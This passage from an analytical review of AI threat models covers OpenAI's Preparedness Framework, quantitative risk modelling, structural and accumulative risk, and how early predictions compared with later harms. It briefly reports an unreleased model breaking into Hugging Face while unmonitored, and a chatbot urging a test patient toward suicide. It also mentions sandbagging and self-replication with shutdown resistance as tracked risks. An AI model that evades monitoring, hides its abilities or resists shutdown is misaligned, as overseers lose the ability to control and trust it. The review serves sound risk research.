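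OpenAI's answer is a second list, "Research Categories", of dangers that don't yet meet the criteria but may lead to severe harm. It includes nuclear weapons, sandbagging, and AI systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these dangers, and may later track them. Some already affect its decisions. For instance, if OpenAI finds sandbagging, it may assume that the model's capabilities match a cautious upper estimate. But the categories have no High or Critical thresholds of their own.

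This is a reasonable reply for dangers that researchers could learn to measure by studying the model. It doesn't help much with chatbot dependence, which isn't on either list. A better test of sympathetic conversation still wouldn't show how many people will come to rely on it, because the missing information is about the people. The reply is also less convincing when OpenAI drops a danger from the framework altogether, as it did with persuasion in version 2. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that the whole purpose of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems, which is OpenAI's own argument about lead time.

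Read literally, the "net new" criterion includes old crimes that AI has made cheap, contrary to a second objection. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if it couldn't be produced with existing tools at that scale, by that kind of person or for that cost. Fraud by a gang that used to send a thousand personalised emails a day, and can now send a million for the same money, would therefore meet the criterion. It would more likely fail on severity, because the losses would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

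The choice of baseline causes a more serious problem. Suppose that each of ten models makes an attack 10 per cent more likely than the one before. No single release looks alarming, but by the tenth model the attack is about 2.6 times as likely as at the start. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Comparing every model with the tools of 2021, as OpenAI does for biological weapons, would reveal the whole increase. But version 2 also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

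Capability thresholds also depend on the developer's judgement of its own models. After one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the company admitted that it hadn't been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A safeguard that switches on at a certain level of ability will switch on too late if the developer underestimates the model.

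Developers can reduce this problem by acting before they are sure. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a different model, and paused any work on it that didn't meet stricter security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model two days later.

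The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, although the interruption was brief and partial. Version 2 had called for a halt until OpenAI specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it let the company decide what that standard was. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier outside assessment, had praised the clearer thinking in version 2 about how tests and safeguards fit together, but concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment because OpenAI hadn't said how confident it had to be that the safeguards would work.

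## The case for modelling the whole path from capability through use to harm

When OpenAI rates a model High, it is judging what the model could help someone do, not estimating how many people are likely to die as a result. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds the same gap in most public attempts to estimate AI risk. It describes capabilities as "sources of risks, not risks themselves". A car's top speed is likewise a source of danger, but nobody could work out a country's road deaths from it without knowing how many people drive, on what roads and how often drunk.

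On this third position, a capability score is one input to a calculation of harm in deaths or dollars, and the other inputs are facts about use. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, call this risk modelling. The modeller builds a scenario that sets out the steps from the source of a risk to the harm, then estimates how likely and how damaging that scenario is. They reviewed five industries, including nuclear power and finance, and found that all five combine such estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers don't yet understand the inner workings of their models well enough to offer firm guarantees, so for now they have to rely mostly on the estimates.

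### From a test score to yearly damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They want AI regulators to be able to set limits like those in American aviation, where a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

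The analysts first choose scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal gang that breaks into a hospital's network, locks its files and demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues use categories that allow 560 combinations, so they keep only a small, representative set of plausible ones. Amateur hackers, for instance, don't normally attack well-guarded military systems.

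They then describe each scenario with four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The chance of success is the most complicated, so they break it into steps. Suppose the gang must get into the network, avoid detection and lock the files, with chances of 50, 40 and 20 per cent at these steps. Multiplying the three gives an overall success rate of 4 per cent. An AI model that raises the last chance from 20 to 60 per cent triples that rate to 12 per cent, while one that raises the chance of getting in from 50 to 60 per cent brings it only to 4.8 per cent. A modest ability that helps with the step most likely to fail may therefore matter more than a model's most impressive ability.

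If the gang has more than one way to complete a step, the analyst calculates the chance that all of them fail. With two independent ways into the network that work 30 and 20 per cent of the time, both fail 56 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.8), so the gang gets in 44 per cent of the time.

The analysts first estimate these numbers for a world without AI models, using historical records and incident reports. To estimate the uplift, they show experts a task from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). They might ask, for example, how likely a criminal gang with full access to a model would be to develop a particular piece of malware if this were the hardest programming task the model could solve. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them. They give a range as well as a best guess, and a computer repeatedly draws random values from these ranges to produce a range for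 the yearly damage. One scenario can take the experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using a language model to simulate the experts.

To check the reviewing process, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. The test was clever, but it involved only one person. It also can't show that the other nine probabilities were right, only that they didn't look wrong to him.

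A better check is to compare the forecast with what happens. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage as in a world without AI, and yearly losses hardly change, the analysts know to look for a mistake. A forecast of "significant" damage would be much harder to prove wrong. One of Murray and colleagues' risk models predicts that ransomware gangs will each carry out many more attacks of a certain kind once AI models master a benchmark called BountyBench. They expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice. Working out the cause would be harder, since AI models and attacks both keep changing.

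### Weak points in the numbers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list what is still missing. Murray and Papadatos are among the co-authors, so some of this is self-criticism. The most basic problem is that forecasts of catastrophes that haven't happened can't be checked against a historical record. Flood insurers can test their models against past floods, but analysts of AI-assisted epidemics have no past cases to use.

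Most current risk models also treat their factors as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose two steps each have a 10 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, both succeed 1 per cent of the time. If the same ability determines both, they could succeed together as much as 10 per cent of the time, so an analyst who assumed independence could underestimate the chance of both succeeding by a factor of ten. Estimating these connections is laborious, because ten factors make 45 pairs.

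Attackers and defenders also respond to each other, sometimes within hours, while most risk models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence. Using language models in place of scarce experts is circular, because the models help to assess systems of their own kind.

Analysts can cover only a few of the possible scenarios, so their estimates of total harm are probably too low. This matters a lot to a regulator deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release, but much less to one choosing between two defences. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree about the yearly damage and still rank the defences in the same order. They recommend building several risk models and comparing them, as climate scientists do.

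### A rare attack and a common habit

The same kind of arithmetic can put a rare attack and an everyday use of AI on one scale. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Take first an attack with a virus. Ten people in the world would attempt it, and each tries once every ten years on average, which makes one attempt a year. Without AI, an attempt has a 0.01 per cent chance of success. A model raises that to 0.06 per cent, an uplift of 0.05 percentage points. A successful attack kills a million people. The model's contribution to expected deaths is then:

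10 attackers × 0.1 attempts a year × 0.0005 uplift × 1,000,000 deaths = 500 deaths a year

Now take a chatbot with 500 million users, 1 per cent of whom are at serious risk of suicide. One in a thousand of these people dies by suicide each year, and a tenth of those deaths would not have happened without the chatbot:

500,000,000 users × 0.01 at risk × 0.001 chance of death × 0.1 due to the product = 500 deaths a year

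Because each result is a product, making any one factor ten times larger raises the total to 5,000, and making it ten times smaller lowers the total to 50. Which factor matters most depends on how far each could really be from its estimate, and the arithmetic alone can't show that.

| Factor | Invented value | Could it be ten times higher or lower? |
|---|---|---|
| **Virus attack** | | |
| Attackers | 10 | Possibly. An easier attack might tempt more people. |
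| Attempts per attacker per year | 0.1 | Probably not higher, because each attempt takes a long time. |
| Uplift | 0.05 percentage points | Easily. One better model could raise it tenfold or more. |
| Deaths per success | 1,000,000 | Yes. Viruses differ enormously. |
| **Chatbot use** | | |
| Users | 500 million | No. The company can count them. |
| Share at risk | 1% | Unlikely. Surveys give a rough figure. |
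| Yearly chance of death | 0.1% | Unlikely. Death records give a rough figure. |
| Part due to the product | 10% | It could easily be ten times lower, or even negative if the chatbot prevents more deaths than it causes. |

Uplift matters most to the estimate for this attack because it is very uncertain and likely to change. Deaths per successful attack are almost as uncertain, but a new AI model wouldn't necessarily change them. Uplift can also affect the number of attackers, a connection that Murray and colleagues say they don't yet measure. If a better model raised uplift tenfold, and ten times as many people attempted the attack because it was easier, expected deaths would rise a hundredfold, to 50,000 a year. A developer worried about this attack is right to watch capabilities closely.

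The estimate for the chatbot depends mostly on the share of deaths caused by the chatbot, which a capability test can't measure. To estimate that share, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use the chatbot, or who use different versions of it. A redesign that cut the share from 10 to 1 per cent would prevent 450 deaths a year, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

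The two totals are equal, but the model would cause only about one extra successful attack every 2,000 years, while the chatbot deaths would occur every year. Someone could accept both totals and still give the attack higher priority, because a million deaths at once might overwhelm the hospitals and governments that survivors would need. OpenAI's five criteria give weight to that difference, which a yearly average does not show.

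### How ordinary use might end in catastrophe

Both calculations count separate deaths with fairly direct causes. Murray and colleagues don't claim their method works for more diffuse risks, such as disruption of the labour market, whose effects cascade over time. Yet several researchers think ordinary use of AI could lead to a catastrophe through such cascading effects. If they are right, a threat model that leaves out ordinary use may miss some of the worst dangers as well as the everyday ones.

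The nuclear example that Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave when they introduced structural risk shows how this might work. A country with nuclear weapons deters attack because it could strike back even after being hit. If AI helped a rival process enough data to find the country's missiles and submarines, the country's leaders may fear losing them and feel pressure to fire first in a crisis, even if they want only to defend themselves. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons. Competition could also push armies to give weapons more autonomy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought his country would do this only if adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating "at machine speed".

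Researchers could check parts of the nuclear path before any war by asking whether AI has made submarines easier to find and whether governments have put their forces on higher alert in response. Secrecy would make this difficult, but the steps are clear. The general category of structural risk is less useful for prediction. *Thinking About Risks From AI* also links AI to monopolies, unemployment and loss of privacy, but only names the mechanisms. Almost any accident has some structural cause, as the Uber crash did, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

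*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent AI abruptly destroys humanity or ruins its future, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until some event causes a permanent collapse. That event might be modest enough for a healthier society to survive, so the trigger alone doesn't explain the catastrophe.

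Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance is routine. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

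Capability-centred threat models already cover attacks that could black out three continents. Kasirzadeh adds the claim that the same attack would do far more damage after years of manipulation and unemployment. Researchers could test part of this by comparing how quickly places with high and low public trust recover from real blackouts. But she leaves open how much damage a society can absorb before it reaches a critical threshold. She answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms by arguing that accepting the complexity makes it possible to design better monitoring, and she proposes early warning signals and computer simulations. Until someone specifies the signals and thresholds, her hypothesis would seem to fit almost any bad decade.

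In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that needs no triggering event. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI could do most of this work better, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. People would earn less and have less to spend. Governments would rely on taxes from AI profits, as some states rely on oil revenue, and would have less reason to listen to voters. Automated security forces could stop protests before they had any effect. All this could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

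Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed the AI companies and shared out the money, they would solve the economic problem but worsen the political one, because people would rely on the state for their income when it no longer relied on them.

Their account is the easiest of the three to check. American workers have received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would be noticeable. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make, how much popular content people still create, and how many people have personal relationships with AI. (Other researchers have begun to measure disempowerment in real chatbot conversations.)

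These figures could show that institutions depend less on people, but the argument holds only if people also lose influence as a result. Oil-rich states offer a partial test. Norway has remained a democracy, so a government can stay responsive even when much of its money comes from sources other than its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to run the country. No existing state shows what would happen if AI did nearly all the work. The scenario also depends on AI becoming better than people at most jobs, so it gives no reason to stop tracking capabilities.

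Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse, when people also organise and resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union, for example, regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does.

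The objection is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and expects citizens to resist surveillance, though governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. The loom-breakers also failed to stop the looms. But neither account shows that resistance would usually fail, so both describe a possible outcome without establishing how likely it is.

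### Four questions that divide the positions

The critics, the defenders of capability-centred threat models and those who want to model the whole path disagree partly about priorities. They also disagree about four things that evidence can help to settle:

1. Did earlier threat models foresee the harms that have appeared? If they did, the problem may be that developers ignored the warnings. If use-centred threat models foresaw harms that capability-centred ones missed, developers have a reason to change where they start.
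2. How large are the harms? Defenders can accept that chatbots harm some people and still think the numbers too small to compete with an epidemic. Critics need evidence of how many people are affected and how much of the harm is due to the product.
3. Can a risk change while the model's capabilities stay the same? If a new setting or business model can make a product much more dangerous, a capability score can't measure that danger by itself.
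4. Have the dangers expected from greater capability arrived? If they have, the early attention to capabilities looks justified. If they haven't, critics have a stronger case about the frequent dangers, such as fraud, than about the rare ones, for which a clean record is weak evidence.

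## What the threat models of 2018 to 2023 predicted

The threat models of 2018 to 2023 mention most of the harms that people now argue about. They devote whole chapters to propagandists, hackers and fraudsters, but only brief mentions to lonely people, pupils and firms that wanted cheap text. Some documents deliberately exclude these last three groups.

### Attackers first

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* began at an Oxford workshop in February 2017. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors looked about five years ahead and sorted attacks into digital, physical and political. They started from general properties of AI. For example, a trained system can do a task more cheaply than a person, and anyone with enough computing power can run more copies of it.

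From this they predicted that if AI did the research and writing for phishing messages, criminals could send tailored messages in bulk, and people who had never been worth the effort would become targets. Criminals normally have to choose between reaching many people and having a good chance of fooling each one. Spear phishing, which uses messages tailored to one person, works well but takes hours of skilled research. Generic phishing rarely works and makes money only because it is so cheap to send.

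Brundage and his co-authors illustrated this with Jackie, an invented office worker who likes model trains. An AI system learns of her hobby from her online profile and shows her an advertisement for a train sale. The brochure she asks for infects her computer. In another scenario, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside follows a ministry's own robots into the building and kills the finance minister. The political chapter covers fake videos of politicians, personalised propaganda and automated surveillance.

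*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) mentions spam mainly as a success story, because the big email companies had good filters. Face-swapped pornography, which had begun to spread online while the report was being written, gets one paragraph near the end of the political chapter. Brundage and his co-authors took it as an early sign that people would stop trusting video, and the paragraph doesn't discuss the people whose faces were used. The report also describes bots that flood the internet with noise until true information is hard to find. This is quite close to slop, except that Brundage and his co-authors expected someone to do it as an attack.

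*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) left out unintended harm and indirect effects such as mass unemployment, so dependence on chatbots and cheating at school were outside its scope. None of its three chapters on attacks covers biological weapons, though it mentions biology as a field that had already argued about whether to publish dangerous research.

In early 2018, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" identified no publicly documented attack that used AI. It cited a survey in which 62 per cent of respondents at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year.

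### The text generator that OpenAI held back

A year later OpenAI had to decide what to do with GPT-2, a real model that could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject, although it took a few tries to get a good sample. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. A separate list of good uses began with writing assistants and better dialogue agents, which pupils now use to write essays and lonely people use for company.

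OpenAI at first published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, then released the larger ones in stages over nine months. Some researchers thought this was a sensible precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 before releasing the full model. The researchers divided possible attackers into amateurs, people with enough programming skill to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those that work for governments. They watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and abuse before, and found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no sign that anyone was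 writing the code. The talk had declined by May, and they thought press coverage had caused it. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues warned that governments and skilled criminals would have been much harder to spot.

GPT-2 could already deceive people. Researchers at Cornell University showed readers hand-picked fake news stories it had generated. Readers found stories from the second-smallest version credible about 66 per cent of the time, and those from the two largest versions around 75 per cent of the time, about the same as real articles from *The New York Times*. Yet almost nobody on the forums was using this ability, which supports the critics' view that a capability alone predicts little.

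Solaiman and colleagues' explanation involves both capability and use. GPT-2 couldn't reliably write convincing messages without a person checking them, so it saved a spammer little work. They expected this to create demand for a public service that produced text in bulk, and they warned that an easy interface could let unskilled people do harm, as an app had already done by making face-swapped videos easy to create. They couldn't say when this would happen. OpenAI began offering access to its next model, GPT-3, the following June, at first to a small group of customers.

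The 2019 report lists chatbots under entertainment in a table of benefits. It mentions education in brackets, as an example of where people might need to detect machine-written text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, went slightly further. More than two years before ChatGPT, it briefly mentioned fraudulent academic essays in a list of possible misuses.

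### Two broader lists

The two best-known documents of 2021 focused less on attackers. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues began with the energy and money that large models require, and pointed out that the people most exposed to climate change were among the least likely to benefit from these models. They then argued that text from the internet over-represents some groups and repeats their prejudices, and that developers were collecting too much of it to know what it contained.

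The "parrot" of the title is a model that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning, because people normally assume that fluent text comes from someone who means something by it. Bender and colleagues worried that this would lead people to trust false or bigoted text, and that extremists could use models to fill message boards with it. The same assumption helps explain why people confide in chatbots, but neither emotional attachment nor homework was among the paper's main concerns.

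Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, listed 21 risks in six areas and marked each as observed or anticipated. Discrimination and toxic language came first, malicious use fourth, and harm from conversation with chatbots fifth. They thought people would overestimate a chatbot that seemed human, use it in unsafe ways and tell it private things that others could exploit. They traced these risks partly to how companies design such products, which makes this part of the list use-centred.

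They also argued that a model that is right 99 per cent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it and stop checking. Capability tests tend to obscure this risk. They also described how doctors tested a medical chatbot built on GPT-3. When a fictitious patient asked whether they should kill themselves, the chatbot answered that they should.

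Weidinger and colleagues listed 21 risks, and none of the headings mentions schoolwork or emotional dependence. They excluded risks that depend on specific applications or need abilities several years away. They also excluded models that combine language with images, which put sexual deepfakes out of scope. They finished the work in summer 2021 and expected to have missed risks that would become visible only with time.

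### What OpenAI prepared for and what it met

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is unusual among these documents because a developer checks its own threat model against events. Brundage and seven colleagues compared what the company had expected with its experience with paying customers, which spanned nearly two years by early 2022.

OpenAI had prepared mainly for malware and for influence operations, in which a government or political group covertly tries to sway public opinion. It had designed its rules and detection systems around dangers such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious code from Codex, its programming model. It then caught hundreds of people and groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI hadn't anticipated some of these and hadn't expected others to be so common. Its two examples were spam for dubious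 medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies.

One of OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-3 targeted the wrong problem. The company had capped the length of the model's output because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then tested longer output with a small number of customers and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. The company came to believe that short posts might be the greater risk, since they can draw attention to misleading content that already exists.

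OpenAI based the mistaken cap on a study of use, not on a capability-centred threat model. It had looked at what real propagandists did and assumed they would do the same with AI. A new tool can change people's habits, so evidence about old habits may be as misleading as a list of what a model can do.

OpenAI had two other regrets that fit the critics' case better. It had first thought of GPT-3 as a tool for its own researchers, so it filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have for a product. It had also found that the standard academic tests often didn't reflect the misuse it saw. Many tests ignored who was using the model and for what, or used multiple-choice questions when real customers asked for free text. Some left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found correlated with misuse. The company also gave an early and fairly exact description of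 slop, noting that fully automated copywriting could benefit the people who publish it and still be bad for the information ecosystem as a whole.

The retrospective contains no counts, which seriously weakens it as evidence. A reader can't tell whether medical spam outnumbered propaganda by ten to one or merely turned up more often than expected. Someone selling pills is also easier to catch than a government agency. OpenAI reviewed its customers' plans and limited how much text they could generate, so it may have discouraged some of the propagandists it had prepared for. The limit on length probably contributed little to this, given the trial's results.

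### Twelfth on a list of twelve

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, lists twelve risks. The list begins with hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, includes influence operations, weapons and cyberattacks, and ends with overreliance. A footnote says that the list isn't meant as a hierarchy, so overreliance coming last is little evidence that OpenAI thought it mattered least.

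In its passage on overreliance, OpenAI warned that users who trust a model too much may miss its mistakes, especially in subjects they know little about. As they grow comfortable with it, they may fail to develop new skills or may lose important ones they already have. OpenAI expected the problem to grow as models became more capable and reached more people, because errors would be harder to notice. The warning could describe a pupil who lets a chatbot write every essay, but ChatGPT had already been public for more than three months, so the prediction was not especially bold.

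OpenAI's response to each risk is more informative than the order of the list. It recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, from fields including education and human-computer interaction as well as chemistry and nuclear risks. The experts testing for weapons risks compared the model with search engines and found that it sometimes saved hours of research. They couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances, and many of its answers were vague or wrong. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also let the Alignment Research Center, an independent group, test GPT-4's ability to copy itself and acquire money, which was poor.

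To reduce overreliance, OpenAI provided documentation, used cautious wording in the model's answers and made some changes to how the model refused requests. Its early studies suggested that cautious wording might make the problem worse, because users came to trust a model that sounded careful. OpenAI left much of the rest to other companies that built products on GPT-4, advising them not to imply that the model was human and to consider how its tone or apparent personality might affect users. This was good advice, and it applied equally to OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT. OpenAI mentioned sycophancy in a footnote about bias.

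OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that were already "top of mind" in universities and AI companies. This seems to be how a threat model goes wrong, since experts find the risks they know how to look for and their findings become the next list of risks.

### The warning from 1976

OpenAI used "overreliance" to mean trusting a model when it is wrong, but people can also grow attached to a chatbot that never tells them anything false. The clearest early warning about such attachment came from Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which described how people reacted to ELIZA, his therapist chatbot. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

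The professionals disturbed Weizenbaum just as much. Some psychiatrists thought a program like ELIZA could become an almost automatic form of therapy, and one group suggested that a single computer system might handle several hundred patients an hour. He replied that some uses of computers are wrong however well the machine performs, including any attempt to replace a human role that depends on respect, understanding and love.

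Weizenbaum's threat model was almost entirely about use. He based it on an observation about people and a guess at what institutions would do to save money, so it didn't require a forecast of better computers. He did not foresee companies that would earn more the longer a lonely customer kept talking. His evidence was a handful of anecdotes, which could show that attachment happens but not how often, or whether it does lasting damage.

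### Predictions and outcomes

Several of the predictions about attackers came true quite precisely, though some took years. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of scammers who used ChatGPT and often targeted American men in their forties in medical jobs by replying to their posts about golf. This resembles the example of Jackie, who was targeted through her interest in model trains. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation, and accounts that sought help with phishing and malware. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reported that OpenAI later banned accounts linked to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.

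Spammers, the subject of the last item on the GPT-2 list, used the kind of service that Solaiman and colleagues had expected. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes spammers who used an OpenAI model to write a different message for each website. Nobody stopped them for four months.

The table compares how much attention the early documents gave to eight harms with what has happened since.

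| Harm | Prominence from 2018 to 2023 | Outcome by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Influence operations** | Very high. A main subject in 2018 and OpenAI's chief worry until 2022. | Common, with less visible effect on elections than many people expected. | Foreseen and stressed |
| **Fraud** | High. Tailored phishing was a leading example in 2018. | Common. | Foreseen and stressed |
| **Cyberattack** | High. It had its own chapter in 2018. | Criminals use AI, and AI agents can find software flaws themselves. | Foreseen and stressed |
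| **Spam** | Low. Filters seemed to have it under control. | Common. | Foreseen, given little weight |
| **Sexual deepfakes** | Low. One paragraph in 2018, and outside the scope of the language-model lists. | Common. | Foreseen, given little weight |
| **Companion dependence** | Low, except in Weizenbaum's work. Later writers said more about mistaken trust. | Real for some users. How many is disputed. | Foreseen, given little weight |
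| **Schoolwork** | Very low. A bracket in 2019 and a phrase in 2020. | Very common. | Foreseen, given little weight |
| **Biological attack** | Absent from the main chapters in 2018, and high by 2023. | No publicly known case that depended on AI. | Foreseen, not yet seen |

None of the eight was entirely unforeseen. The surprises were details, such as the propagandist's preference for short posts. The harm that came closest to being unforeseen is the chatbot that feeds a user's delusions over weeks or months. Weizenbaum had seen something like it on a small scale, but it doesn't appear in what OpenAI published about GPT-2 and GPT-4 or in the 2022 retrospective.

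The rows don't divide neatly into capability and use. The three harms that early writers stressed all involve an attacker with a serious purpose, such as winning an election or robbing a bank. Dependence and homework involve no attacker. Spam and sexual deepfakes involve petty attackers, such as a pill seller or a schoolboy with a grudge, and people who advised governments on security may have found them less interesting than a foreign intelligence service.

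### Hindsight, ranking and resources

A long list of AI risks will probably be right about something, but it gives little guidance on what to prepare for. If a list has 21 risks, a later reader can match one to almost any headline, particularly if the wording is loose. "Overreliance" can be read to cover a wrong diagnosis, a forgotten skill and heartbreak, but OpenAI's 2023 passage on it discussed only the first two kinds of harm.

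A fairer test is what people ranked highly and what they spent money and time on, because both require trade-offs. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of a GPT-2 model for nine months over concerns about fake and abusive text. It partnered with four outside institutions to study whether readers believe machine-written disinformation, how extremists might use GPT-2, how to detect its output, and how biased it was. None was asked to study how talking to a chatbot every day affects people. At the end of 2023, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set up a dedicated team for catastrophic risks and tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and a group of threats that included biological weapons (OpenAI, 2023). Its persuasion scale runs from writing a poor newspaper article to being able to make almost anyone act against their own interests. The scale measures how well a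 model changes minds, so a chatbot could score low even if its users came to depend on it.

By this test, the critics are mostly right about what developers neglected, although the developers' priorities may still have been right. OpenAI also planned to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", but only catastrophic ones.

A good prediction can also seem exaggerated if people prepare for it. A company that blocks propagandists early, for example, will find fewer of them in its records. Preparation probably doesn't explain why Solaiman and colleagues found so little sign of GPT-2 misuse, even on public forums, months after the smaller versions were available to anyone. The simplest explanation is that the model wasn't yet useful enough to criminals.

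Brundage helped write the 2018 report, the GPT-2 follow-up and the 2022 retrospective, and Jack Clark helped write the first two. Because the three documents share authors, their agreement in ranking influence operations near the top is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. The overlap also makes the retrospective more persuasive, since Brundage had spent four years warning about propaganda and had no obvious reason to report that so much of the misuse was something else.

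## What incident records and usage data show

Incident databases and usage data help check how the early threat models ranked harms. Incident databases are public collections of reported cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Usage data, which come from surveys and AI companies' records, describe how people use chatbots day to day. The two overlap little. Recorded incidents often involve someone who set out to deceive or humiliate another person, while most recorded conversations are about ordinary things like recipes and cover letters.

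### Developers, researchers and the news

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers describe with the harms that journalists report. The developers' risks come from model cards, the documentation that developers attach to models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. The researchers' risks come from the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The harms come from the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025, which were based on 4,406 media reports and are reviewed by volunteer editors.

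They then used a language model to sort the incidents and the developers' risks into the repository's seven categories. When they tested this method on the repository's own entries, it matched the human labels 83 per cent of the time. The table gives the results for five categories.

| Category | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious use** | 4% | 17% | 22% |
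| **Misinformation** | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| **Privacy and security** | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| **Social, economic and environmental harm** | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| **Overreliance and loss of agency** | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The other two categories, biased or toxic output and technical failure, together make up 81 per cent of what developers wrote about and 51 per cent of incidents, so the problems that most worried developers do occur. In one incident, a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers.

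These results only partly support the critics of capability-centred threat models. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15 per cent of incidents, and developers hardly mention malicious use of any kind. But researchers gave overreliance more than three times the share it has among incidents. If incidents were the right guide to priorities, researchers would be worrying too much about dependence on chatbots, which is the opposite of what the critics believe. Rao and colleagues instead call the researchers' attention to slow harms forward-looking, because such harms take longer to appear and reporters are less likely to cover them.

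The percentages are also a crude measure of what experts care about. A framework usually lists each kind of risk once, however common it is, so fraud and the loss of human creativity may each get one entry. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, 52,983 contained only the unfilled template. Fewer than a tenth of the 37,401 mentions were distinct, and Rao and colleagues counted repeated text in this comparison, so a warning that one developer wrote and hundreds copied could count hundreds of times.

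Fraud is neglected mostly in model cards. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (Brundage et al., 2018) made tailored phishing a leading example, and the gap between researchers and incidents on malicious use is only five percentage points. The people who write well-known threat models are often not the ones who publish models.

### Who did it and who suffered

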